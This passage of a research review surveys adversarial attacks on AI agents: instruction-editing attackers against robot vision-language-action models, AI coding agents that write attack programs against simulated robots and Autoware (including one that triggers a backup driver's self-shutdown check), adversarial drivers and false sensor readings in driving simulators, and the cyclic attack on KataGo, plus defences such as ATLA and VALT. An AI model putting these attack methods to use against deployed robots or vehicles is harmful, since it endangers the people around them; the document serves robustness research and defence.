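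*ANNIE* (2025) attacks the camera images. A learned policy chooses which direction to push the arm's movement, much as the director does in PA-AD. The attack succeeded in 50% of trials with this policy, 30% when it always pushed the arm towards a person, and 10% when it pushed in random directions.

The researchers also attacked recorded image and movement sequences from a task in which a real robot arm cuts an apple, then replayed the results on the arm. In four of ten trials, the arm pointed its knife at a nearby person and moved closer. The replay shows that the altered movements are physically dangerous, but not that the attack would work while the robot reacts to live images.

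Other attackers change only the instruction. In *SABER*, Wu, Shi and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a small language model to edit instructions for six fixed robot models in simulation. It could change up to 200 characters and use its editing tools up to four times. They trained it against one of the robot models and tested it against all six on tasks it had not seen. Average task success fell from 93.9% to 73.3%.

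Most of that drop came from one of the four task groups, where success fell from 100% to 51.1%. The tasks in this group have the same objects and layout and differ only in their goal, so the robot depends heavily on the instruction to know what to do. In the other three groups, success fell by 9 to 16 percentage points.

Training made the attacker barely more effective. The trained attacker cut the robots' success rate by 16.7 points, while an untrained one based on GPT-5 mini, with the same tools, cut it by 14.5. With 60 test episodes per robot model, that difference is roughly one episode per model. But the trained attacker changed fewer than half as many characters, so a person checking the instructions would be less likely to notice.

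*Uncovering Linguistic Fragility in Vision-Language-Action Models via Diversity-Aware Red Teaming* (Tong, He and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger drop. Its attacker cut the average success of two models, π0 and OpenVLA, from 93.33% to 5.85% in simulation. π0 still completed 65% of its tasks when Wu, Shi and colleagues attacked it. The two attackers worked under different rules, so the gap does not mean that one group tested weaker robots.

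Tong and colleagues also trained their attacker to produce varied instructions, because an attacker that repeats a few tricks can succeed often while showing developers few faults.

For all such attacks, it matters whether the edited instruction still describes the same task. The tools in *SABER* can misspell a word, but they can also replace it or swap an object's attributes. If an edit turns "red mug" into "blue mug", a robot that picks up the blue mug has followed its instruction, even though the result is counted as a failure. A developer would need to check the edited instructions before attributing every failure to the robot.

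### Attackers that rewrite their own programs

*Program-Level Adversarial Co-Adaptive Self-Play for Robotic Security* (Benaharon, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the newest attackers, AI coding agents that write programs to attack robots and do not need to train a neural network for each victim. Opposing agents wrote programs to defend the robots. After each round, both sides saw the results and the opponent's tested code, then revised their own. The language models' weights did not change, so these attackers are not adversarial policies in the strict sense. Like adversarial policies, though, they improve through repeated attempts against a robot whose walking policy stays fixed.

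The attackers could send messages on the robot's internal network, which is a strong but plausible assumption. The paper cites a vulnerability disclosed in February 2026 in the Unitree Go2, whose programming interface lacked authentication and let an attacker on a nearby network install code.

In the humanoid experiment, a simulated G1 had to walk three metres on flat ground. It succeeded in all 16 runs without an attack, including eight with the defence switched on. Over eight rounds, 30 of the 40 attack programs stopped an undefended robot. The researchers then ran each of those 30 three times against the defence from the same round, and the robot reached its goal in only 11 of 90 runs.

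The defence did solve some specific problems. One attack slowly increased a false tilt reading, and its early values passed the defender's filter. In the fourth round, the defender lowered the largest tilt it would accept from 0.35 to 0.22 radians (about 20 to 13 degrees), and the robot reached its goal in two of three runs. Later attackers adapted by keeping other false readings just below the defender's limits. A filter that rejects only large tilts would also probably miss the 3-degree errors that toppled ANYmal.

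Benaharon and colleagues ran a second experiment with Autoware, an open-source driving system, on a simulated 60-metre road with no other traffic. The car reached its goal in 18 of 40 matches, ran out of time in 16 and crashed in six. In the third round, the defender added a backup driver that could control the car directly, and the car reached its goal in all five matches.

The backup driver was programmed to switch itself off if it detected another program sending commands to the same controls. In the next round, an attacker sent such commands on purpose, so the backup driver switched off and the car crashed. Each experiment was a single eight-round run on one simple task, so the counts are a poor guide to how often defences fail in general. The crash does show that an attacker can exploit a safety check.

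## What have learned attackers revealed about self-driving software?

Another car can force a crash that no driver could avoid, so a crash in a driving simulator does not prove that the driving software made a mistake. This is one reason Gleave and colleagues left driving out of their 2019 experiments. Driving is also not a zero-sum game, because both cars lose in a collision and both gain when traffic flows smoothly. An attacker trained only to lower the victim's score may ram the victim or block the road.

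Researchers have been training attackers to test driving software for years. Wachi (2019), in *Failure-Scenario Maker for Rule-Based Agent using Multi-agent Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, trained adversarial agents to make a rule-based driving program fail, because failure cases get harder to find as software becomes more complicated. A list of crashes helps developers only if they can tell which crashes the software should have avoided.

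### Could a careful driver have avoided the crash?

A simple test looks at how much room the victim had. *Teach-to-Crash* (2026), which uses language models to generate crash scenarios, examines the two seconds before impact. It counts a crash as avoidable if at any moment the victim had at least 5 metres of free space to one side, or if the clear distance ahead was greater than

d = v² / (2 × 6.5) + 1.5

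Here v is the victim's speed in metres per second, and 6.5 m/s² is its assumed maximum braking. At 15 m/s, d is 18.8 metres.

The formula does not allow for reaction time, and it can give the wrong answer when a car swerves suddenly. If a car cuts in one second before impact, the road ahead may have been clear half a second before that, and the test then counts the crash as avoidable. The paper treats the result as weak evidence of a fault.

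A stricter test checks whether a different driver could have avoided the same crash. UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane-keeping systems, uses a "careful and competent" driver as its standard, and researchers have built computer models of such a driver. *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles* (Xiao, Yan and colleagues, 2026) replays each crash with the attacking car on the same path and a model driver in place of the software. If the model driver avoids the crash, the paper attributes the original crash to the software.

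Their main model driver can brake but not steer. It calculates two risks, each between 0 and 1. PFS is high when the driver could not stop in time if the other car braked hard, and CFS is high when a collision is imminent. The driver then brakes at

b = PFS × b_comfort, if CFS = 0

b = b_comfort + CFS × (b_max − b_comfort), if CFS > 0

Suppose comfortable braking is 3 m/s² and maximum braking is 6 m/s². With a PFS of 0.8 and no imminent danger, the driver brakes at 2.4 m/s². With a CFS of 0.5, the driver brakes at 4.5 m/s². The model also includes a reaction delay and increases braking gradually.

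The attacker in this study first learns from recorded traffic, then trains with PPO to hit the victim, a research planner in simulated city traffic. Xiao and colleagues compared it with a rule that steers a car into the victim's path and with two published methods, SafeSim and STRIVE. STRIVE comes from *Generating Useful Accident-Prone Driving Scenarios via a Learned Traffic Prior* (2021). They also tested a simpler version of their attacker that represents one likely manoeuvre at each planned step instead of eight.

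| Attacker | Crashes the model driver would avoid | Time steps with unrealistic motion |
|---|---|---|
| STRIVE | 7.3% | 36.39% |
| Interception rule | 21.1% | 73.08% |
| SafeSim | 44.8% | 12.94% |
| Xiao and colleagues, simplified | 45.2% | 27.40% |
| Xiao and colleagues, full | 88.7% | 0.04% |

By this standard, a developer who counted every STRIVE crash as a planner fault would have been wrong more than nine times in ten. The first column gives shares of crashes, so it does not measure how often the planner crashed.

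The full attacker is rewarded for approaching and hitting the victim. As the paper describes it, the reward has no term for whether the crash was avoidable, and the model driver is used to assess the crashes afterwards. The high share of avoidable crashes therefore probably comes from how the attacker drives. The simplified attacker's share was only half as large, which supports this explanation.

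The share of crashes judged avoidable also depends on the model driver. For the full attacker, it was 79.7% and 97.1% under two alternative models. The same 73.8% of crashes were avoidable under all three models, and only 2.2% were unavoidable under all three. In simulated roundabouts, the avoidable share under the main model fell to 57.5%, partly because braking is less useful against a car coming from the side.

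The replay can make the software look better or worse than it is. The model driver only brakes, so it may fail to avoid some crashes that a good human driver would have avoided by steering. But it also has an easier task than the software had, because the attacking car no longer reacts during the replay. An attacker that could adjust its path might have hit the model driver too.

### What a realistic attacker may miss

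Limits on the attacker's motion rule out impossible manoeuvres. Xiao and colleagues count motion as unrealistic if the car accelerates or brakes at more than 7 m/s², accelerates sideways at more than 3 m/s², or changes its acceleration too abruptly. Physically realistic motion does not guarantee a fair test, because a car that stays within these limits can still cut in so late that nobody could stop in time.

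In *KG-ASG* (2026), one attacking car may hit the victim, while others may help create the danger but must not collide with anyone. All of them must respect the road layout and traffic signals. These rules make it clear which car caused the impact, but they exclude drivers who run red lights, a danger that real cars face.

Another approach rewards the attacker for driving like a person. *Adversarial Safety-Critical Scenario Generation using Naturalistic Human Driving Priors* (2024) found that an attacker with more freedom to accelerate, brake and steer caused odd crashes, such as hitting the victim from behind at extremely high speed. When the attacker had learned from human driving, all its crashes were of types the paper classes as natural.

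Restricting attackers to natural driving makes the crashes they cause more relevant to ordinary traffic, but it can hide weaknesses that adversarial policies are good at finding. The blocker in You Shall Not Pass won by lying in a posture that no normal opponent would adopt, and a reward for natural behaviour would have discouraged it. A developer could run both kinds of attacker and report their results separately. Even when the attacker drives naturally, a crash may not be the tested software's fault, since people also cause crashes that others cannot avoid.

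### Attacks by other cars

In *Adversarial Agent Behavior Learning in Autonomous Driving Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Srinivasan, Paras and Bera (2025) ran an opponent attack in Highway-env, a simple two-dimensional traffic simulator. They trained the victim with PPO among rule-based cars on a four-lane highway. They trained the attacker with TD3, an algorithm that learns from stored experience. Both agents could change lanes, speed up, slow down or do nothing.

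The attacker received 1 point if only the victim crashed, 0.5 if both cars crashed, and −1 if only the attacker crashed. This discourages ramming less than it seems to, because an attacker that can ram the victim every time gets 0.5 points per episode. If failed attempts score 0, trying to make the victim crash alone is better only when it works more than half the time.

The attack lowered the victim driver's reward. Srinivasan and colleagues then trained a new driver among the adversarial cars, and over 100 runs it got more reward and lasted longer than the original. They report no collision rates and did not check which crashes were avoidable, so the result shows that the original driver did worse in hostile traffic, but not how often it was at fault. They also did not train a new attacker against the new driver.

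*Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* also used Highway-env, but its attackers are bystanders with no task that conflicts with the victim's. They influence the victim only by moving on the same road. They cannot see the whole scene or the victim's reward, and they learn only at the end of an episode whether the victim succeeded. A network with memory therefore estimates a reward for each step, and training adjusts the network so that these estimates add up to the final result. For example, if the victim's failure is worth 1 and the estimates for three steps are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6, they add up to 0.9, so training adjusts the network to raise the total.

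| Scene | Victims | Attackers | Other cars | Success without attack | Success under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | 3 | 3 | 2 | 100% | 12% |
| Intersection | 1 | 3 | 2 | 72% | 28% |

On the highway, attackers trained with the estimated rewards cut the victims' success rate by about 90 percentage points, compared with 25 for attackers trained with a traditional reward of the kind that Gleave and colleagues and Wu and colleagues used. At the intersection, the reductions were about 45 points with the estimated rewards and 30 with the traditional one.

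However, the victim can fail by crashing, running out of time or breaking a traffic rule, and the paper doesn't report how often each occurred. Three bystanders could cause many of these failures by driving slowly side by side. Failures without a crash can be common. In one experiment in *Robust Driving Control for Autonomous Vehicles* (Fan, Wei and colleagues, 2025), a victim under a different kind of attack reached its goal in only 3.4% of episodes, crashed in 45.3% and did neither in the rest.

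### False readings at the right moment

Input attacks largely avoid the problem of forced crashes because the other cars drive normally. If the victim almost never crashes with accurate readings but often crashes with false ones, the false readings caused the difference. This comparison doesn't show whether such errors could occur in a real car.

In *Sharpening the Spear*, Fan, Lei and Chang (2025) attacked driving agents in SUMO, a widely used traffic simulator. The agents had to turn left across traffic at an intersection without lights, or merge from a slip road. Each agent controlled only its acceleration, and received its own speed and heading and the distance, direction and velocity of up to six nearby cars.

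The attacker could falsify these readings in at most four of an episode's 30 steps. At each step it chose whether to attack and a target acceleration for the victim. It then used the victim's gradients to find a false observation that produced that acceleration, much as the actor does in PA-AD. Its reward was 1 for a crash that followed an attack and 0 otherwise.

An attacker that gets so few strikes and is rewarded so rarely can easily fail to learn. Fan, Lei and Chang therefore trained an "expert" network to imitate successful attacks by earlier attackers, and penalised the new attacker for deviating from it. The penalty's weight shrinks as the new attacker's average return approaches the highest possible return. In the simplest version of their formula, if the highest possible return is 1 and the attacker's average return rises from 0.2 to 0.7, the gap falls from 0.8 to 0.3 and the penalty's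 weight falls by 62.5%.

The table gives average collision rates over five training runs, with ε = 0.05. PPO, SAC and TD3 are the algorithms used to train the victims.

| Victim and task | No attack | Attacker without expert | Expert-guided attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, left turn | 2% | 54.7% | 63.7% |
| PPO, merging | 0% | 82.5% | 82.5% |
| SAC, left turn | 1% | 72.3% | 81.2% |
| SAC, merging | 1% | 69.8% | 70.3% |
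| TD3, left turn | 1% | 39.2% | 80.5% |
| TD3, merging | 0% | 65.5% | 56.0% |

About three false observations per episode were enough to make these drivers crash most of the time. The expert raised the collision rate by an average of 8.4 percentage points, but most of that increase came from the TD3 driver's left turn. The average increase across the other five cases was less than 2 points.

Without the expert, collision rates in the TD3 left turn varied widely between training runs, which suggests that some attackers hardly learned to attack. Two simpler ways of using the same expert achieved collision rates of 79.8% and 78.2% in that task, so having examples to copy seems to matter more than the method of fading them out. In the TD3 merging task, all three ways of using the expert did worse than training without it, so a developer who relied on the guided attacker alone would have underestimated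 the software's weakness there.

### Can training against attackers make the driver safer?

Fan, Wei and colleagues used the left-turn task to train a driver to withstand false readings. Their method, IGCARL, trains the driver against an attacker that can act at every step. The driver earns its speed divided by 15 m/s at each step and loses 1 point for a crash, while the attacker is rewarded only for crashes. This makes the method *general-sum*, meaning that the attacker's reward is not the driver's reward with the sign reversed.

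A driver that travels at 13 m/s for 15 steps and then crashes, ending the episode, has a return of 15 × 13/15 − 1 = 12. If an attacker keeps the driver stationary for all 30 steps, the driver's return is 0. An attacker trained to minimise the driver's return would therefore do better by keeping the car stationary than by causing a crash.

IGCARL also constrains the driver in two ways. When the readings are accurate, the driver's actions must be safe by the attacker's estimate of collision risk, and false readings must not change those actions much.

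Wei, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Threats, Focused Defense*, trained a driver for the same manoeuvre against an attacker limited to five strikes per episode. So few strikes produce little training data, so they stored attacked and normal steps separately and drew half of each training batch from each store. The table compares collision rates for both hardened drivers and for ordinary PPO drivers:

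| Driver and attack | No attack | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.03 | ε = 0.05 | ε = 0.07 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, strikes at any step | 0% | 58.7% | 96.5% | 99.0% | |
| IGCARL, strikes at any step | 0% | 4.0% | 25.5% | 12.8% | |
| PPO, at most five strikes | 0% | | 82.2% | 87.3% | 90.0% |
| Wei and colleagues, at most five strikes | 0% | | 3.7% | 4.4% | 38.7% |

Both methods made the driver much harder to attack, but the second driver's protection was much weaker beyond ε = 0.05, which a test that stopped there would not have shown. The second driver was also slower, averaging 10.98 m/s without an attack, compared with 12.97 m/s for the PPO driver.

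In the IGCARL results, the driver crashed less often at ε = 0.05 than at 0.03. This is puzzling because an attacker with the larger budget can use every false reading available with the smaller one, so the best attack on a given driver cannot get weaker. If both results are for the same driver, the attacker at 0.05 missed attacks that would have caused at least twice as many crashes. The researchers may instead have trained a separate driver for each budget. Either way, 12.8% is only a lower bound on the crash rate the best attacker could cause.

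Fan, Wei and colleagues report that IGCARL raises the success rate by "at least 27.9%" over earlier methods. This is a relative increase at ε = 0.05, where the rate rises 19 percentage points, from 68.2% to 87.2%. At ε = 0.01, three of the earlier methods had slightly higher success rates than IGCARL.

The strength of the comparison also depends on how well the older drivers were trained. Without an attack, DARRL, an earlier defence, crashed in 1.5% of episodes in the IGCARL study but in 18.3% in the study by Wei and colleagues. The two groups share several members and used the same manoeuvre, so a difference this large suggests that results depend heavily on the details of training.

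Neither study reports training a new attacker against the finished driver, so the low collision rates may partly reflect the driver's familiarity with one attacker. The paper on neutral agents tried this, but only in StarCraft II. One defence held the victim's success rate at 82% against the original attackers, but the rate fell to 38% after the attackers retrained with a different number of units. Simply retraining a team of victims against fixed attackers raised their success rate under attack from 0% to 80%, but lowered their success rate without an attack from 95% to 35%.

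### Models that drive from camera images

The drivers in SUMO and Highway-env receive a short list of positions and speeds. *End-to-end* driving models turn sensor data such as camera images directly into driving decisions, so an attacker can target the images. *Adversarial Flow Matching for Imperceptible Attacks on End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) lists printed patches beside the road and interference through vehicle communication networks as possible methods of attack.

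Many attacks on these models use recorded images. In this kind of *open-loop* test, the model's steering doesn't change the images it receives next, so the model can't correct an early mistake or make it worse. In a *closed-loop* test, each action affects the next observation. *AD²* (2026) compares several earlier attacks on complete driving systems and finds that some used only recordings, while one ran in a closed loop but without traffic. Its own tests attack camera images, continuously or at intervals, in a closed loop with other traffic.

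*ReasonBreak* (2026) ran closed-loop attacks on two versions of Alpamayo, a driving model that produces written reasoning and a planned path. Attacks on the path succeeded in 72% of cases against the first version and 48% against the second. Attacks on the reasoning changed its meaning in 48% to 62% of cases for the first version and 40% to 44% for the second. An attack can succeed without causing an accident, so these figures are not crash rates. Some runs were unsafe even without an attack, but in those cases the attack tended to make the car leave its lane or the road sooner.

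### How close are these tests to cars on the road?

All of these experiments used research drivers or driving models in simulation, and none attacked a complete commercial driving system. Some victims were very simple. Fan, Lei and Chang trained each driver for only 14,000 time steps, or roughly 500 full-length episodes. Highway-env deliberately omits realistic sensors and detailed vehicle physics. The weaknesses may therefore be specific to small, briefly trained networks. A real car may also have a separate safety system that can override its driving policy.

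The false readings may also be physically large, because ε again applies to rescaled numbers. The drivers can observe cars up to 200 metres away. If the software scaled 200 metres to 1, an ε of 0.05 would let the attacker shift a car's reported position by 10 metres, which could easily be the difference between a safe gap and a dangerous one. The SUMO attackers also need white-box access.

Autoware, which Benaharon and colleagues attacked, is closer to a deployed system, but their test had no other traffic, so it reveals little about how Autoware handles hostile drivers. Xiao and colleagues tested only vehicles, and point out that pedestrians and cyclists would need their own limits on motion and rules of responsibility.

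None of these studies shows that driving companies use learned attackers in their own safety tests, or that regulators ask for them. The clearest link to regulation is the model of a careful driver in UN Regulation 157, which Xiao and colleagues use to judge crashes after an attack. That regulation covers automated lane keeping, where braking is often the right response, so researchers would need different driver models to judge crashes at junctions and roundabouts.

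## Do greater skill or adversarial training protect an agent?

Most of the victims so far were research robots and driving programs of moderate ability, so their failures might only show that they needed more training. Wang and colleagues tested this explanation on KataGo, which plays Go far better than any human. They expected it to be unusually hard to exploit. Go is zero-sum, so training an agent to win also trains it to resist opponents. Cycles like the one in You Shall Not Pass can undermine self-play, but Czarnecki and colleagues had argued in 2020 that such cycles become rarer in real games as players improve.

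KataGo's neural network takes the board position as input, and its main outputs are a probability for each possible move and an estimate of the chance of winning. When KataGo plays using only the move probabilities, it is about as strong as a top-100 European player. Normally it also uses *tree search*, which explores possible continuations and evaluates them with the network. Each *visit* adds one position to the search. Wang and colleagues estimate that with 4,096 visits per move, KataGo is much stronger than the best human players.

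### Training an attacker to predict its victim

The attacker uses a smaller network of the same general design and 600 visits per move. It trains on games against a fixed copy of KataGo and learns only from its own moves, so that it exploits KataGo rather than imitating it.

The attacker's search also differs from KataGo's. Whenever it is KataGo's turn in a simulated continuation, the attacker feeds the position to KataGo's network and samples a reply, which requires gray-box access. In self-play, a program can predict its opponent's replies with its own network because the opponent is a copy of itself. If the attacker did this, it would predict KataGo's replies as if KataGo played like the attacker.

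To save time, the attacker models KataGo as replying without searching. Wang and colleagues also built a version that simulates KataGo's search in full, but predicting a victim that uses 512 visits this way would take about 512 times as much computation.

The attacker starts from random weights, so at first it loses almost every game. It can still learn something from those losses because its network also trains on side tasks, such as predicting which player will own each point at the end of the game. A *curriculum* starts the attacker against an early, weaker version of KataGo without search, and moves it to a stronger version whenever its win rate passes a threshold. Once the attacker can beat the newest network, the curriculum gradually increases that network's search, up to 131,072 visits.

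### The ring that KataGo fails to defend

The first successful attacker exploited a scoring rule. When KataGo played without search, the attacker tricked it into passing too early, then ended the game while ahead under computer Go rules. Training the attacker took 20.4 GPU-days, or 0.13% of the compute used to train KataGo. Wang and colleagues then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing while it could still affect the result, and the attacker lost all 1,000 games it played against the modified KataGo. They then trained a new attacker against this version, and it found a more serious weakness.

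In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid, and each tries to control more of the board. Stones of one colour that touch along the grid lines form a group. A player captures an enemy group by filling every empty point next to it.

The new attacker places a small group of stones and lets KataGo surround it with a ring, while surrounding that ring from outside. KataGo could save the ring by capturing the small group inside, but it plays elsewhere until the attacker fills the last empty point and removes the whole ring. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and often detects the danger only one move before the capture.

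This *cyclic attack* won all 1,000 games against KataGo without search and 97.3% of 1,000 games at 4,096 visits. In 50 games at each higher setting, it won 82% at a million visits and 72% at ten million. With so few games, the true rate at ten million visits could plausibly be from 58% to 84%. At ten million visits, KataGo takes more than an hour per move on a powerful home computer.

More search helps KataGo, but not much. The attacker still won most games when KataGo searched about 2,400 times as much, using ten million visits instead of 4,096.

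The attacker trained for 2,223 GPU-days, which Wang and colleagues put at 14% of KataGo's training compute. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, used a higher estimate of KataGo's compute, which lowers the share to 10%. Either share is a large amount of compute, so KataGo's skill may have increased the compute needed for the attack even though it did not prevent it.

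### A weak player with one good trick

The attacker beats KataGo but loses to amateurs, so its wins point to a specific flaw in KataGo rather than greater skill at Go. *Human games*, a page on the project's website, describes how Tony Wang, a novice player and one of the researchers, beat the attacker convincingly. The attacker was at a disadvantage because it predicted his moves as if he were KataGo, but a strong Go player would not need an accurate model of a novice to win.

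The attack also works on other superhuman programs, though less well. Without further training, the attacker won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. Any wins are notable for a player this weak, particularly since it was still using KataGo's network to predict its opponents' moves.

People can use the trick much more effectively. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, studied the attacker's games and then won more than 90% of his own games against a top-ranked KataGo bot online, without help from a computer. He also won after giving the bot nine free stones at the start. A human professional with that advantage would almost never lose. Other players have since used cyclic attacks against several leading programs. Someone could therefore train an attacker on an open-source program and use the strategy it learns against a commercial one they cannot query.

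Timbers and colleagues found similar weaknesses in a private copy of AlphaZero, the program whose training method KataGo builds on. Wang and colleagues report that this attacker won 90% of games when the victim played without search and 65% when the victim used 800 visits. The attacker predicted the victim's moves with the victim's own network. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) points out that both attacks need computationally intensive tree search, and proposes a way to find situations that an agent handles badly without training an attacker.

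An agent's skill in ordinary games is therefore a poor predictor of how well it will do against an attacker. KataGo had played enthusiasts and professionals for years, but Wang and colleagues know of nobody who had exploited the ring before.

### Fine-tuning against a known attacker

The obvious fix is to train the victim against the attacker that beat it. Gleave and colleagues tried this on the runner in You Shall Not Pass, training one version against only the adversarial blocker and another against either that blocker or a normal one, chosen at random for each episode. The adversarial blocker's win rate fell from 87% to about 10% against both versions.

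The runner trained only against the adversary lost its ability to get past a normal blocker. Training against both opponents largely avoided this, but the normal blocker won 57% of games against the resulting runner, up from 48% against the original. The original runner may have relied on cues that help against normal blockers but are easy to manipulate.

Gleave and colleagues then trained new adversaries against both repaired runners, and these won at least as often as the first adversary had. The first adversary had made the runner fall without touching it, but the new ones lay on the ground and tripped it. The repair seems to have removed one way of confusing the runner and left it vulnerable to a physical obstacle.

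### Training an agent to tolerate false readings

Researchers have developed a wider range of defences against input attacks. The simplest is a *robust regulariser*, an extra penalty during training for an agent whose behaviour changes too much when its readings change slightly. The 2020 paper by Zhang and colleagues that introduced the state-adversarial model adds a term of the form

κ · max over ŝ in B(s) of D(π(· | s), π(· | ŝ))

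B(s) is again the set of allowed false readings, D measures how far apart two sets of action probabilities are, and κ sets the penalty's strength. Suppose a walking robot applies 10 newton-metres of torque when its knee sensor reads 30 degrees, but 18 newton-metres at 31 degrees. If the budget is one degree, training with the penalty tends to narrow that gap. RADIAL, which Oikarinen and colleagues proposed in 2021, also aims to keep an agent's behaviour steady when its readings change.

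An agent that responds steadily can still follow a risky plan, as the agent on the grid showed. In *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness*, Nakanishi, Kubo and colleagues (2025) illustrate the problem with the example of crossing a valley in fog, where a long, wide bridge is safer than a short, narrow one. An agent can learn to choose the wide bridge only if its training accounts for the consequences of false readings.

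*Alternating Training with Learned Adversaries* (ATLA), which Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2021, does this in a loop:

1. Freeze the agent and train an attacker to lower its return.
2. Freeze the attacker and train the agent on the false readings it produces.
3. Repeat both steps.

The goal is to find the policy with the highest return against its own strongest attacker. ATLA needs about twice as many training steps as ordinary PPO because both the agent and the attacker have to learn. PA-ATLA replaces the attacker with PA-AD, the director and actor described earlier.

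WocaR trains the agent without training an attacker. The agent learns its usual estimate of future reward and an estimate of the worst return it could get if its readings were false, and training uses a mixture of the two.

The method that Nakanishi and colleagues propose, VALT, goes further in the same direction. The attacker's return is the agent's return with the sign reversed, so the agent's own estimate of future reward can also show which false readings would hurt it most. One version, VALT-SOFT, chooses a false reading ŝ with probability proportional to

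p(ŝ | s) · exp(−V(s, ŝ) / α)

where p gives every allowed reading equal weight, V(s, ŝ) is the return the agent can expect if it acts on ŝ while the true state is s, and α controls how strongly the choice favours harmful readings. With α = 1 and two possible readings that lead to returns of 10 and 8, VALT-SOFT picks the more harmful one 88% of the time. VALT-EPS instead mixes random readings with the worst one it can find by following gradients.

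Nakanishi and colleagues tested VALT and the other defences, except RADIAL, on four simulated robots. The attacks were random noise, gradient methods, SA-RL and PA-AD. The table gives each agent's average return under the attack that lowered it most. The SAC algorithm reuses stored experience, so it needs fewer steps than PPO.

| Training method | Hopper | Walker | HalfCheetah | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
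| PPO | 871 | 540 | −128 | −404 |
| PPO with regulariser | 1,528 | 281 | 2,839 | 3,196 |
| ATLA | 1,806 | 2,359 | 3,504 | 2,408 |
| PA-ATLA | 1,020 | 1,625 | 3,235 | 2,700 |
| WocaR | 1,575 | 3,791 | 1,566 | −637 |
| SAC | 2,979 | 337 | −51 | −1,953 |
| SAC with regulariser | 2,947 | 5,180 | 2,026 | 68 |
| VALT-EPS | 3,212 | 3,442 | 4,647 | 1,487 |
| VALT-SOFT | 2,986 | 4,981 | 3,584 | 2,757 |

Robust training clearly helps in most cases, but no method is best for every robot. VALT-EPS did best on Hopper and HalfCheetah, while a regulariser alone did best on Walker and Ant. Each method's scores vary a lot between episodes, and each cell describes only one trained agent, so small differences are weak evidence that one method is better than another.

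Even the best defence for each robot left some weakness. Under attack, the best-defended Hopper lost 3% of its own unattacked return, Walker 11%, HalfCheetah 23% and Ant 42%. Hopper has the fewest inputs and Ant by far the most, which fits the idea that agents are harder to protect when an attacker can falsify more inputs. However, the attack budgets also differed, and were largest for HalfCheetah and Ant.

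Protecting an agent can lower its score when it is not under attack. On HalfCheetah, an ordinary SAC agent scored 10,985 without an attack, while the VALT-EPS version scored 6,027. On Ant, VALT-SOFT did not lower the score; it scored 6,719, compared with 6,583 for the ordinary agent.

A defence can also look much better than it is if the attacks used to test it are too similar. A Walker agent trained with a regulariser still earned a reward of about 4,000, close to its normal 4,323, against SA-RL and PA-AD attackers trained with PPO. It earned less than 300 when the same types of attacker were trained with SAC.

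### Training against a population

An agent that trains against a single attacker may learn to counter only that attacker's style. Population training instead trains the agent against a set of different opponents. In 2022, Czempin and Gleave tested this in Simple Push and Laser Tag. New attackers could still exploit the agents but needed more training, and larger populations tended to give more protection.

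More elaborate methods expand the population during training. In *policy-space response oracles*, each round trains a new policy to beat a mixture of the existing ones, then adds it to them. This should be more likely than self-play to find a strange but effective strategy, such as lying down in front of a runner. Wang and colleagues and Tseng and colleagues both suggest such methods for Go but did not test them, probably because training each new policy would take a lot of compute.

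### What would a robust Go program look like?

For an image classifier, researchers can define robustness as giving the same answer for every image within a set distance of the original. This definition has no obvious equivalent for a Go program. Tseng and colleagues propose three definitions, which they think also suit other kinds of agent.

*Human robustness* depends on the kind of mistake an agent makes. An agent is not human-robust if an ordinary skilled player, asked to choose some of its moves, would consistently and deliberately get a much better result without hindsight. In this thought experiment, an all-knowing observer can interrupt the game at any point and decides when the player steps in, because a person could not be expected to know in advance where the agent will fail.

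*Training-compute robustness* is the least compute needed to train an attacker that wins a given share of games while using no more computation per move than the victim. Researchers can only establish an upper limit on it, because an undiscovered attack may need less compute. For a 50% win rate, it cannot exceed the victim's own training compute, since repeating the victim's training would produce an equally strong opponent.

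*Inference-compute robustness* is how quickly the victim's results against an attacker improve as the victim searches more. A natural baseline is how quickly its results improve against a copy of itself with a fixed amount of search. If the victim needs more extra search to beat the attacker than to beat the copy, search is correcting its mistakes poorly.

### Three attempts to protect KataGo

KataGo's developer began to repair the weakness in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of self-play games from hand-written cyclic positions. That share later rose to a few tenths of a percent. By May 2023, Wang and colleagues' original attacker won none of 50 games against the new network at 32 visits. After another 1,155 GPU-days of training, the attacker won 47% of 400 games at 4,096 visits.

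Tseng and colleagues attacked a December 2023 version of KataGo, which had trained on such positions for a year. One of their attackers won 91% of games at 512 visits with a new trick, the *gift attack*. In this attack, KataGo needlessly gives up two stones, apparently predicting that it will take one back, but a rule against repeating an earlier board position forbids the recapture. The mistake is odd because the network's input marks the moves that this rule forbids. A second attacker won 65% of games at 4,096 visits with another form of the ring.

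The developer added positions from both attacks to KataGo's training in February 2024. By May, at the same search settings, the gift attack's win rate had dropped from 91% to 0% and the cyclic attack's from 65% to 3%. Tseng and colleagues then trained an attacker from the earlier study for another 293 GPU-days. Using a larger, longer ring, it won 75% of games at 4,096 visits. The extra training used about 0.7% as much compute as the victim's training, so building a new attack from an older one may take very little compute.

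To build their own defence for KataGo, Tseng and colleagues alternated between training KataGo and training an attacker for nine rounds. In each round, KataGo played 18% of its training games against the latest attacker and the rest against itself. The attacker then trained against the improved KataGo. When KataGo searched with at least 16 visits per move, it usually learned to beat the latest attacker and all the earlier ones.

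The hardened KataGo still lost to new attackers. The attacker from the ninth round won 59% of games at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536. Tseng and colleagues also trained an attacker that had never faced the intermediate versions, starting from an early network that did not yet use the ring. It discovered a ring anyway and won 81% of games at 512 visits, with less than 5% of the victim's compute. The repeated training also seems to have made KataGo weaker in normal play, since the original version won 66% of games against the hardened one at 4,096 visits.

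Tseng and colleagues' last defence was to use a different type of network. KataGo used a convolutional network, which combines information from neighbouring points layer by layer. Its developer had suggested that such a network might learn a local rule for judging whether a group is safe, and that the rule fails for large groups. A *transformer* can relate distant points directly, so the team trained one through self-play. An attacker beat it in 78% of games at 65,536 visits, again with a ring.

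The table shows the main results. An attacker's compute includes the training of any earlier attacker it started from.

| Victim | Visits | Attacker's compute, as share of victim's | Attacker wins |
|---|---|---|---|
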